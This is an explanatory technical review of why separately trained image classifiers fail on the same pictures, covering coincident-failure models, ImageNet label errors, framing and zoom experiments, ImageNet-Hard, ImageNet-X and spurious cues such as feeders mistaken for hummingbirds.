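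Voting does not help here either. Eckhardt and Lee count a vote as failed if more than half of the voters are wrong. With any odd number of models, the majority is always wrong on the hardest 15% of images and wrong half the time on the middle 25%, so the vote again fails on 27.5% of images. If five models made independent errors, their vote would fail on about 13%. A real vote could do somewhat better than 27.5% if the models' wrong labels differed.

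The example is deliberately extreme, because in most applications few inputs make half of the population fail. In Eckhardt and Lee's own illustration, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and no input makes more than a tenth of them fail. Voting helps a good deal in that case, but it takes 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, while a calculation that assumes independence gives five.

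#### Models built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume a single population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. Each image then has two difficulties, and their covariance replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(dA, dB)

The covariance is positive if the images that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that if the covariance is negative, the pair does better than independent models would, and it describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. In the invented example, if a second method had the same mix of difficulties but all its hard images were among the 60% that are easy for the first, two models, one from each method,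 would never fail on the same image.

Littlewood and Miller's version therefore suggests that combining different systems may help, but only if different inputs are hard for different systems. The 11 models that Meding and colleagues chose for their variety evidently did not differ enough, since at least ten of them failed on each picture in a shared 11.5% of the set.

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed in a million tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on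 two tests eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake, such as forgetting one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objected that some of them had described it inaccurately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent such failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same problem with AI coding agents, reporting 429 joint failures in a million tests of 48 agent-written programs, where independence would predict 115.

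#### Why the formula fits every explanation

The difficulty of an image does not show why models fail on it. Difficulty will be close to 1 if the official label is wrong, because nearly every good model will disagree with it. It will also be close to 1 if the object is almost hidden, if the training data that all the models used contain nothing like it, or if all the models have learned the same misleading feature. These causes all add to the variance in the same way, and the formula gives the same rate of joint failure for each.

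Difficulty also depends on which models are tested. A picture that every network trained on ImageNet misclassifies may be easy for networks trained on other data. To find out why a picture is hard, researchers have to change the labels, the training data or the models and see whether it stays hard.

### Wrong and missing labels

Some of the pictures that all models get wrong are mislabeled. In an earlier audit, which Meding and colleagues used, a program flagged 5,440 validation pictures with suspicious labels, and five people then checked each one. The audit found wrong labels on about 6% of the validation set. Meding and colleagues conclude that wrong labels strengthen the pattern but do not cause it, and that they account for only a small part of the pictures that all models get wrong.

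Their numbers allow a rough check. Of the 5,440 flagged pictures, 2,643 were among the intermediate pictures for the 11 models, so the other 2,797 must have been among those that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong. The group that nearly all got wrong contains about 5,750 pictures. Even if all 2,797 belonged to it, more than half of the group would not have been flagged. Wrong labels therefore can't be the main explanation, unless the program missed a great many. But they may explain more than a small part of the group, because a program that looks for suspicious labels is much more likely to flag pictures that models get "wrong" than pictures that they all get right.

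Meding and colleagues generated an artificial dataset in which every label was correct by construction. It contained pictures of random noise in 100 classes that differed only in how strongly the pixels varied. Adjacent classes were easy to tell apart at one end of the scale and nearly identical at the other. Networks trained on these pictures again had high error consistency and a similar split between pictures that all networks got right and pictures that all got wrong. The pattern can therefore arise without wrong labels, simply because some classes are hard to separate.

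Missing labels are a larger problem than wrong ones. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but roughly a fifth of the pictures show more than one kind of thing. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a photograph labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. The usual score counts the answer "barn" as an error. Across their 962 models, such missing labels accounted for up to 60% of all top-1 errors. Some classes also overlap. An African elephant with tusks also fits the separate class "tusker", and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are two different classes. "Sunglass" was among the ten classes on which Meding and colleagues' original network did worst.

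A panel of experts examined the remaining mistakes of two of the best models of 2022. According to Peychev and colleagues, 298 of the 676 mistakes the panel reviewed were in fact correct, were ambiguous, or had a wrong or problematic official label. The panel also sorted 378 errors by one of the models, a large vision transformer called ViT-3B. It judged 242 to be confusions between very similar classes and attributed 52 to spurious cues.

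These figures are compatible with Meding and colleagues' findings, although they make labels look much more important. Peychev and colleagues found that missing labels account for a growing share of errors as models improve. A ResNet-18 that gets 31% of the pictures wrong makes many genuine mistakes, while most of a nearly perfect model's remaining errors are disputed. The audit that Meding and colleagues relied on also looked for wrong labels, and "ox" is not a wrong label for a picture of an ox and a barn.

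Peychev and colleagues sorted each model's errors separately and did not count joint failures, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how many shared failures are false alarms. But a missing label affects every model tested on that picture, so it probably contributes more to shared failures than a quirk of one network does. Two models may even give the same "wrong" answer, such as "barn", because the picture contains a barn that the label leaves out.

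Meding and colleagues also tested for ambiguity, but only among the intermediate pictures. At least one of the audit's five checkers disagreed with the others on about 9% of these, almost the same rate as in the whole set. This shows that ambiguity is not the main reason why networks differ on some pictures, but it provides little evidence about the pictures that all of them get wrong.

### Pictures that are hard for networks but not for people

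Another possibility is that the shared failures are simply hard pictures. Meding and colleagues showed nine observers pairs of photographs, one that all networks had got right and one that all had got wrong, and asked which would be easier for a network to classify. The observers chose correctly 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the least successful observer scored 72%.

Meding and colleagues then had eight observers rate 300 photographs, 100 from each group, to find out what distinguishes these pictures. After removing known label errors and balancing the groups, they compared the ratings with the networks' average accuracy.

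| Observers' judgement | Networks' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear main object | 64% |
| Perhaps a main object | 44% |
| No main object | 37% |
| Normal presentation | 61% |
| Slightly odd presentation | 55% |
| Very odd presentation | 34% |

Networks also did worse on pictures that contained more kinds of object, with a correlation of −0.37. This supports the idea that clutter makes pictures hard, but it also fits the missing-label explanation. If a picture contains five kinds of object and has one official label, a model can correctly name any of the other four and still be marked wrong. Meding and colleagues found that no single factor explained the differences between the groups.

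Results also varied by subject. All networks were right on about 60% of the bird pictures and all were wrong on fewer than 5%. For a broad group of tools, containers and miscellaneous objects, all were right on 20% and all were wrong on 10%.

However, a person who predicts that a network will misclassify a photograph may still classify it correctly, for example by seeing at once that it shows a whistle, though an unusual one. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared human answers with those of 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They ranked the pictures by how many classifiers got them right. Human accuracy was only about 8 percentage points higher on the pictures that every classifier got right than on those that none did, according to a straight-line fit. The pictures that were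 hardest for the classifiers were therefore only slightly harder than average for people.

Pictures that people took a long time to label, or disagreed about, were harder for both people and networks. Networks apparently struggle with most of what people find hard and also with many pictures that people find easy. Carelessness may explain part of this mismatch, because the annotators were only about 82% accurate on a simple task, and random slips would make human errors look unrelated to the content of the picture. Still, the result agrees with the low consistency between networks and people that Geirhos and colleagues found.

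### Shared training data and shared features

If these pictures are hard for networks in particular, the networks may have something in common that people lack, such as the labels they learned from. Liu and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on labels from different human annotators. The classifiers still agreed with one another more than with people. The same was true when each classifier had a backbone, the main part of the network that extracts features, chosen at random from ResNet, VGG and Inception. Shared errors therefore don't seem to require shared labels or a shared backbone.

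All of these classifiers learned from the same pictures, though. When Meding and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet, kappa was still around 0.7, so networks don't need to have seen the same photographs to make similar errors. The training data could still be responsible, because both halves came from the same collection. If ImageNet has few photographs of, say, whistles in unusual shapes, both halves will have few of them. Testing for such gaps requires data from a different source. Peychev and colleagues cite research which found that models with different pretraining data and training objectives make noticeably more varied errors, and further research which found that fine-tuning removes much of this variety. A common source of data is therefore a plausible part of the explanation.

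Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, looked for the link inside the networks. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, each on 45,000 randomly chosen pictures from the dataset. For each network, they took the last layer before the output and reduced its activity to 50 main patterns, which they called features. They then matched features between networks by checking whether the features responded to the same pictures.

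A few features appeared in many pictures, and many others appeared only occasionally. The more often a feature occurred, the more networks had learned it. Pictures that the networks classified confidently tended to contain few features, while those they were uncertain about contained more, including many rare ones. Pairs of networks that shared more features also tended to make more of the same mistakes, although the overlap in mistakes varied widely among pairs that shared few features.

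This suggests how networks could fail on the same pictures even if they had no training pictures in common. Any large sample of similar photographs contains the same common features, so every network learns those, but each learns only some of the rare ones. Nearly all of the networks may then misclassify a picture that people recognise by a rare detail. However, Jiang and colleagues did not change a network's features to see whether its errors changed too, so some other similarity between two networks could explain both their shared features and their shared errors.

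Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied networks trained to resist attacks of increasing strength. On ImageNet, the networks' internal representations became more alike as the attacks in training grew stronger, but their answers agreed less often. The lower accuracy that usually comes with such training may explain part of this. The researchers traced the differing answers to the final layer, which turns features into labels. When they retrained only that layer, the networks' answers agreed more often. Two networks can therefore have similar features and still label the same image differently.

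## Small objects, clutter and framing: the zoom experiments and ImageNet-Hard

Networks with different designs and weights often use the same routine to prepare photographs. It resizes a picture until the shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts a 224 by 224 pixel square from the middle. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues note in *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) that resizing and centre-cropping have been standard for ImageNet since AlexNet. For a photograph with a 3:2 aspect ratio, the square keeps about half of the area.

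This routine could be a common cause of failure because it alters a photograph in the same way whichever network comes next. The square may cut off an object near the edge. Small objects lose detail; for example, a bird that spans a tenth of the shorter side ends up about 26 pixels wide.

Unlike testing, training usually cuts out a random part of each photograph and enlarges it. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) points out that objects therefore tend to look larger in training than in testing. In the paper's example, enlarging the test picture by a quarter would make the sizes match. Nearly every network trained in this way should have the same mismatch.

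If framing causes many of the shared failures, a better frame should correct them for several networks at once.

### Cropping ImageNet-A to the object

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and have cluttered or unusual surroundings. They made heatmaps for ResNeXt-50 on 100 of the photographs. In about 70% of these that the model misclassified, the regions that most supported the wrong label did not overlap the object.

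Ten volunteers then drew boxes around the objects. They dropped 127 photographs, including one labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance. Li and colleagues enlarged the crops from the other 7,373 and ran several networks on them without retraining. The last column of the table is calculated from the networks' scores. EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks, and AdvProp is a training method that adds deliberately altered pictures.

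| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 27% |

ResNet-50 starts at zero because the filter kept only pictures it got wrong, so almost any change to them would raise its score. But the other networks were not used to select the pictures, and cropping removed a similar share of their errors. Framing therefore seems to account for about a quarter of the failures on ImageNet-A.

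Cropping both removes the background and enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the crops at close to the objects' original size. It got 16.9% right, compared with 25.2% when the crops were enlarged, so most of its gain came from removing the background. Size mattered more for the smallest objects. For those spanning a sixteenth to an eighth of the frame, doubling the resolution raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%.

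The volunteers could find the objects because they knew the labels, but an object detector has to locate and label each object without that help. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 got 22.3% of the photographs right, while ResNeXt-101 alone got 7.4% right on pictures of the same size. The detector was trained on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, so part of the gain may come from the boxes.

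Li and colleagues also built ImageNet-A-Plus to test which errors remain once framing is no longer a problem. They left out very small objects, cropped the other pictures so that the object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet, and removed any crop that ResNet-50 got right. On the remaining 3,286 pictures, ResNeXt-101 scored 13.4% and EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6%. Two people who had studied the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. So most of these failures transfer between networks even when the object is large, and people can usually name the object.

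The two people were both wrong on 47 of the 600 pictures, compared with about 29 expected if their errors were independent (kappa about 0.18). The networks also did worse on pictures that one or both people missed, so some of the difficulty lies in the objects themselves.

### Trying 324 views of each picture

Taesiri and colleagues tested framing without drawing boxes. They resized each picture to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels, and cut a standard square around each point on a three-by-three grid. They ran the resulting 324 views of each picture through six classifiers.

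Enlarging the ImageNet-A photographs and cropping the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (Other runs in the same paper give a starting score of up to 0.21%, a difference of nine pictures.) The centre was by far the best of the nine positions tested. With the best scale chosen for each picture, ResNet-50 scored about 25 points higher at the centre than at the worst position, compared with a gap of at most about five points on ordinary ImageNet. The standard crop therefore rarely cuts off the object in ImageNet-A. More often, the object is in the middle but is too small or has too much around it.

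Enlarging the middle of the image helped all five networks trained on ImageNet, but CLIP, which was trained on web data, became less accurate when the researchers zoomed in or out. CLIP may already be good at finding the relevant region, or it may need to see more of the surroundings.

The table compares three ways of scoring the ImageNet-A photographs. The middle column uses the label from the zoomed-in view on which the network is most confident. In the last column, a photograph counts as correct if the network gives the true label for any of 36 views.

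| Network | Standard view | Most confident zoomed-in view | Best of 36 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 4.7% | 31.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.7% | 11.6% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.4% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 16.1% | 55.7% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 9.6% | 24.7% | 68.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 76.6% | 97.2% |

The last column is an upper bound, because picking the right view requires already knowing the label. It also gives each network 36 chances. Making 36 different random guesses among the 200 classes would include the right answer 18% of the time. ResNet-50's 55.7% is far above that, but a network whose predictions vary among 20 plausible labels would also do much better than random guessing. Taesiri and colleagues also used the true labels to choose the 36 most useful views for each network.

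With all 324 views, the score means very little, because guessing without repeats would cover all 200 classes and always include the right one. ResNet-50 reached only 66.7% because it often gives the same answer for many views.

Another of their experiments shows how generous this kind of scoring is. They masked the main object in ordinary ImageNet pictures, leaving only the background. ResNet-50 gave the official label to 6% of these pictures in the standard view, but to 30% when a correct answer on any one of a few hundred views counted as a success.

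The middle column is more useful to someone who runs a classifier, because its method does not need the label. The gains are real but much smaller than the upper bound suggests, and the same method lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 75.8% to 73.2%.

### When a tighter frame hurts

Newer models also lose accuracy on ordinary pictures when the frame is too tight. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set, drew boxes around the objects and cropped each picture to its largest object. The accuracy of EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. That of Gemma 4, a 2026 model from Google that answers questions about pictures in text, fell from 75.4% to 69.8%. On crops of every object, EVA-02 scored 58.0%.

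Volkov and colleagues suggest that networks like EVA-02 do badly on tight crops because they were trained on full pictures. This explanation and the gains on ImageNet-A suggest that networks fail when the framing differs from that of their training pictures, whether the object is too small or its surroundings are missing. Zooming in on every picture would therefore replace some shared failures with others.

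They also found that in about 10% of cases, models misclassified the crop of the largest object but correctly labelled a smaller one. This held for models as different as Gemma 4, EVA-02 and DINOv3 (a 2025 network from Meta). A picture with several boxes gives a model several chances to be right, so these figures are partly an upper bound too. The figures also don't show whether the models failed on the same pictures.

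### ImageNet-Hard: what CLIP missed in every view

Taesiri and colleagues used the 324 views to build a new test set. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on several existing collections and kept only the 13,925 pictures it got wrong in every view. After removing pictures that were impossible to classify, such as a completely black one labelled "great white shark", they asked 41 students to check 3,133 doubtful labels. They discarded 2,280 of these pictures and another 370 from overlapping classes such as "tub" and "bathtub". The final set has 10,980 pictures, and they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong.

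Most of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard are not natural adversarial examples, because its sources include drawings and artificially corrupted photographs. CLIP's scores imply that about 5,600 of the original 13,925 pictures came from a collection of sketches. Only about 2,000 were unaltered photographs from ImageNet, ImageNet-A (about 116) or ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Some others, probably not many, came from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs. ImageNet-Hard is therefore better evidence about which models share failures than about why they fail on ordinary photographs.

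OpenCLIP is an open-source project that uses CLIP's method to train models on public collections of web pictures and captions, such as LAION-400M and DataComp.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, used for the selection | 1.86% |
| The same CLIP at higher resolution | 2.02% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 8.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 15.60% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, the best of 68 OpenCLIP models | 15.93% |
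| AlexNet | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.74% |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 18.52% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 23.20% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 39.00% |

The high-resolution CLIP is the original network trained a little further on larger pictures, so it is not independently trained. It shares almost all of the original's failures, and running the two together would add almost no protection.

The OpenCLIP models come from separate training runs, and they share fewer of these failures. Two of them have the same ViT-L/14 design as CLIP, but the one trained on DataComp gets nearly twice as many pictures right as the one trained on LAION-400M, so the failures depend on more than the design. Many of the other OpenCLIP models are small and weak, so their low scores are poor evidence of what they have in common with CLIP.

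ViT-B/32 normally does much worse than CLIP on sketches (27% against 58%) and on ObjectNet (31% against 66%). Yet it correctly classifies 18.5% of the pictures that CLIP missed in every view, more than any OpenCLIP model, including far larger ones, so its errors must partly differ from CLIP's. But 18.5% is also below its usual accuracy on both sources, which suggests that the pictures CLIP misses are harder than average for ViT-B/32 too. Filtering with CLIP clearly penalised CLIP's own family here, whereas ImageNet-A showed little sign of such a penalty for the family of the network used to filter it.

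EfficientNet-L2 did best, but the reason is uncertain because the model is larger than the others, was trained on additional images and takes inputs of 800 by 800 pixels. Enlarging the pictures with an image-generating network before shrinking them to each classifier's input size did not help, and EfficientNet-L2's score fell to 28.4%. These scores date from 2023, so they don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

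Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, give an example of wrong answers that match within a family of models but differ between families. The corrected labels for one ImageNet photograph are "T-shirt", "sunglasses" and "bubble". GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures paired with text, predicted "scuba diver". EVA-02, EfficientNet-L2 and DINOv3, which were fitted to ImageNet's labels, predicted "snorkel". EfficientNetV2 correctly predicted "sunglasses". A vote among the first three models would be unanimous and wrong, but comparing the two groups would reveal a disagreement. On another photograph, of a suspension bridge, the three ImageNet-trained convolutional networks and transformers predicted "pier", while Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2 were right. These two cases were hand-picked, so they show that the pattern exists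 but not how common it is.

Agreement between models can also mislead people who look for wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong. They took the 3,541 pictures on which GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer, which contradicted the official label 14.8% of the time. They then subtracted the rate at which the two models agree on a wrong answer on ordinary ImageNet, 2.6%. But ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen to be hard, so the two models may well agree on a wrong answer more often there, and the true number of bad labels could be lower than 433.

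### Which properties go with errors

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard contain only pictures chosen for being difficult. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) examines what makes ordinary pictures difficult. Trained annotators compared all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and 12,000 training pictures with three typical examples of each picture's class, and ticked any of 16 differences, such as pose, background, lighting, size or a blocked view. The typical examples were the ones ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the most confidence. The researchers then used the annotators' written comments to choose one main difference for each picture.

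They compared the errors of about 2,200 models using an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on pictures with the property / error rate on all pictures

An error ratio of 2 means that a model is wrong twice as often on pictures with a given feature, such as a blocked object, as on all pictures. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratio was slightly above 2 for unusual texture, blocked objects and unusual subcategories, such as a minivan in the class "car". The model had much less trouble with pose, pattern, brightness and partial views. The ratios were similar for models trained on ImageNet alone, on more data, without labels, or with methods meant to make them more robust.

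In a comparison of 209 of the models, most also did badly on pictures with several prominent objects, which supports the idea that clutter is a shared difficulty. The models did not generally struggle with small objects. Small objects may matter less on ordinary ImageNet than on ImageNet-A because ImageNet has fewer extreme cases.

The models agree closely, but some of the groups are tiny. Multiple objects were the main difference in only 41 pictures, and a blocking object in 80. Every model was tested on the same few dozen pictures, so running thousands of models does not make these results much more certain. Pose and background were the main differences in about 60% of the pictures. They largely determine the average, so their error ratio cannot be far above 1, and a low ratio does not mean that an unusual pose is harmless.

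Wrong and missing labels may also explain part of the pattern. Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels are least accurate on the same kinds of pictures that models get wrong. Volkov and colleagues have since found that 33.3% of validation pictures contain objects from several classes and about 12% have wrong labels. That share of wrong labels is twice the share in the audit that Meding and colleagues used.

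Idrissi and colleagues also tested the effect of image preparation directly by training ResNet-50 repeatedly and changing only the minimum size of the random training crops, from the whole picture down to the usual 8% of its area. With smaller crops, unusual poses and partial views became less common among the network's errors, but small objects became more common. Since 8% is the default, many separately trained networks probably share this side effect. However, the error ratio compares the network's error rate on small objects with its average error rate, so it can rise even if the network makes fewer mistakes on small objects.

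## Spurious ImageNet: feeders taken for hummingbirds and other learned shortcuts

Separately trained networks often learn from the same photographs, so any misleading pattern in those photographs is available to all of them. If many of the hummingbirds in a training set are drinking from a feeder, a network can reduce its training error by treating the feeder as a sign of a hummingbird. This is shortcut learning, in which the network relies on a spurious cue that accompanies the object in training but is not part of it.

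Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use "shortcut" only for the worst case, in which a network learns only the cue. More often, it learns both the hummingbird and the feeder. They call a cue harmful if it alone is enough to produce the label. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful cues, then collected ordinary photographs that show the cue without the object.

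### Splitting a class score into parts

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In a ResNet-50, the last layer before the output produces 2,048 numbers for each picture. To compute a class's logit, the network multiplies each number by a weight for that class, then adds up the products and a constant.

Neuhaus and colleagues took these products for all the training pictures of one class and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main patterns of variation in data. One pattern might separate hummingbirds at feeders from hummingbirds in flight. The score of class k for a picture x can then be written as

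f_k(x) = α_1(x) + α_2(x) + ... + α_D(x) + c_k

The constant c_k is the average score for class k across that class's training pictures. Each α is how much one component raises or lowers the score for this picture. The formula shows how much of the score comes from each pattern, without changing the network's answer.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels, within a small limit, to maximise that component's α. This produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network, so they used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes, which tends to produce recognisable objects. For each class, they generated images for the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten that the network most confidently assigned to the class.

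For each of these components, a researcher then inspected the generated image, the five training pictures that activated it most, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. A component counted as spurious if its generated image mainly showed something other than the class, all five pictures contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. There may well be more, because the search covered ten components per class in a single network.

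### Feeders, graffiti and water jets

One of the hummingbird components produced an image of a feeder with no bird. Neuhaus and colleagues checked the training pictures and found that 15% showed a feeder and another 15% showed part of one. A cue can evidently become harmful even if most pictures of the class lack it.

They next looked for photographs with the cue alone. They sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of the feeder component and took the top 625 that their network labelled "hummingbird". They kept those without a hummingbird that three other networks, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B, also labelled "hummingbird". This left 77 photographs, many showing red flowers, so they added pictures of feeders from Flickr. The same search for "freight car" left 179 photographs, in which the cue was graffiti. The searches also excluded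 any photograph that really did show a hummingbird or a freight car, so these counts are not failure rates.

None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is correct for a feeder without a bird, and the network must assign one of them, so "hummingbird" is an understandable mistake. But two of the photographs show bees on a feeder, and all four networks labeled these "hummingbird" too, even though "bee" is one of the classes.

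Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways a cue can cause errors. In the first, which they call spurious class extension, the network applies a class's label to pictures that contain the cue but not the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds or eucalyptus leaves without koalas. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal these errors, because the test set may contain no such pictures. In the second, two classes share the cue. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training set, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". These errors do lower test accuracy, and the correct label, "fountain", is available to the network.

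Both kinds tend to produce the same wrong answer, because the cue favours one particular label, so a vote gives little protection.

### Measuring the cue's effect on other networks

To build Spurious ImageNet, the researchers chose 100 of the features, each from a different class, and collected 75 photographs per feature. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue without the class object. This time only two of the four networks had to give the wrong label.

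The score for each class is the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, this is the probability that a randomly chosen ImageNet test photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a randomly chosen photograph of a feeder alone. A network that always ranks the hummingbird photographs higher scores 1, and one that ranks them no better than chance scores 0.5. The dataset score is the mean over the 100 classes.

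| Network | Trained on ImageNet-1K only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K | Trained on ImageNet-21K only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| DeiT3-S, a small vision transformer | 0.851 | 0.845 | not tested |

ImageNet-1K is the standard training set. EVA-G CLIP, a very large transformer pretrained on other data, scored 0.919, hardly better than the much smaller ViT-B in the middle column.

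A model can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because AUC depends on how probabilities compare, not on which label comes first. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed only handwriting. For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it gave the label to every photograph without a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the puck in the training pictures is often tiny or invisible, so the network learned to recognise hockey players and the rink, which is shortcut learning in their narrow sense.

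### Removing the cue's contribution

Neuhaus and colleagues also use the decomposition in a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. In an invented example, the average hummingbird score is 12. A photograph of a feeder loses 6 points because it lacks a bird and gains 5 from the feeder component, for a total of 11. If the next-best class scores 9, the network predicts "hummingbird". SpuFix removes the 5 points, which lowers the hummingbird score to 6, so the network predicts the other class.

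SpuFix raised the mean AUC of the network used to find the components from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The AUC rose most for "bookshop", from 0.332 to 0.932. Before the repair, the network usually gave ordinary shop fronts a higher "bookshop" probability than photographs of bookshops.

To apply SpuFix to another network, the researchers look for a direction in that network's features that correlates with the original component across the class's training images. They then remove its positive contribution in the same way, without retraining. The gains were modest. ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-1K rose from 0.803 to 0.819, and EVA-G from 0.919 to 0.925. Accuracy barely changed. A single matched direction may capture only part of how the other networks represent the same cue.

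Neuhaus and colleagues also tested SpuFix on 30 photographs chosen without the help of any network, ten each of feeders, buildings along canals (the cue for "gondola") and American flags (the cue for "flagpole"). The original network gave the spurious label to 21 of them, and the repaired network gave it to 7. The test was small and used only one network, but it shows that the errors occur in unfiltered photographs and that the component helps cause them.

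### Is the training set to blame?

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set rather than the classifier. But they kept only photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified, so they were bound to find shared errors.

The errors do not seem peculiar to the four networks used to select the photographs. If they were, other networks should have scored close to 1. Ordinary networks outside the selection, also trained on ImageNet-1K alone, scored from 0.748 for ResNet-101 to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, a transformer-like design. ConvNeXt-B, which was used in the selection, scored 0.802, and EfficientNet-B5 scored about 0.83. The transformers did slightly better than most convolutional networks, possibly because all four networks used in the selection were convolutional, so the selection may exaggerate the problem a little.

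This shows that the errors are shared, but all of these networks were trained on the same pictures with the same 1,000 labels. The table gives a better test of the cause because it compares networks of the same design trained on different data. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K more than halved the gap between ConvNeXt-L's score and a perfect one. ImageNet-21K has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so training on it pushes a network to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K then undid part of the gain for the three larger networks, as one would expect if that dataset teaches the shortcut.

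DeiT3-S and Swin-B, both vision transformers, are exceptions to this pattern. DeiT3-S gained nothing from the extra data, while Swin-B scored only 0.808 when trained on ImageNet-21K and improved to 0.877 after fine-tuning. Networks trained on ImageNet-21K also still confuse "flag" and "flagpole", even though the dataset has a class for each, so a separate label for the cue isn't always enough. Since ImageNet-21K is also much larger, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from better labels and how much from more pictures.

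Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea in *Spuriosity Rankings*, without choosing photographs that fool several models. They found at least one spurious cue in each of 357 ImageNet classes and ranked the validation photographs of each class by how strongly the cues appeared, for example from otters in water to otters on land. They compared accuracy on the ten photographs at each end of each ranking. All 89 models they tested did worse when the cues were missing, by 10 to 30 percentage points.

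The gap also tended to be large for the same classes across models. The class-by-class correlation between two models' gaps averaged 0.69, and the gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models. Wang and colleagues infer that training data matters far more than training method.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Every model was tested on the same 20 photographs per class, so one mislabelled or unusually hard picture would shift all the gaps in the same direction. Nearly all the models were trained on ImageNet, so their training data varied little. The exceptions were CLIP models trained on web data, which did better on photographs without the cue than their accuracy on the others would predict.

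A further experiment is more convincing because it changed only the choice of training photographs. Wang and colleagues retrained the final layer of five networks on the 100 training photographs per class with the weakest cues, stopping once the gap had fallen below 5 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap. The networks must already have contained the features needed to recognise an otter on land, but the final layer gave them too little weight because it had been trained on the usual mix of photographs.

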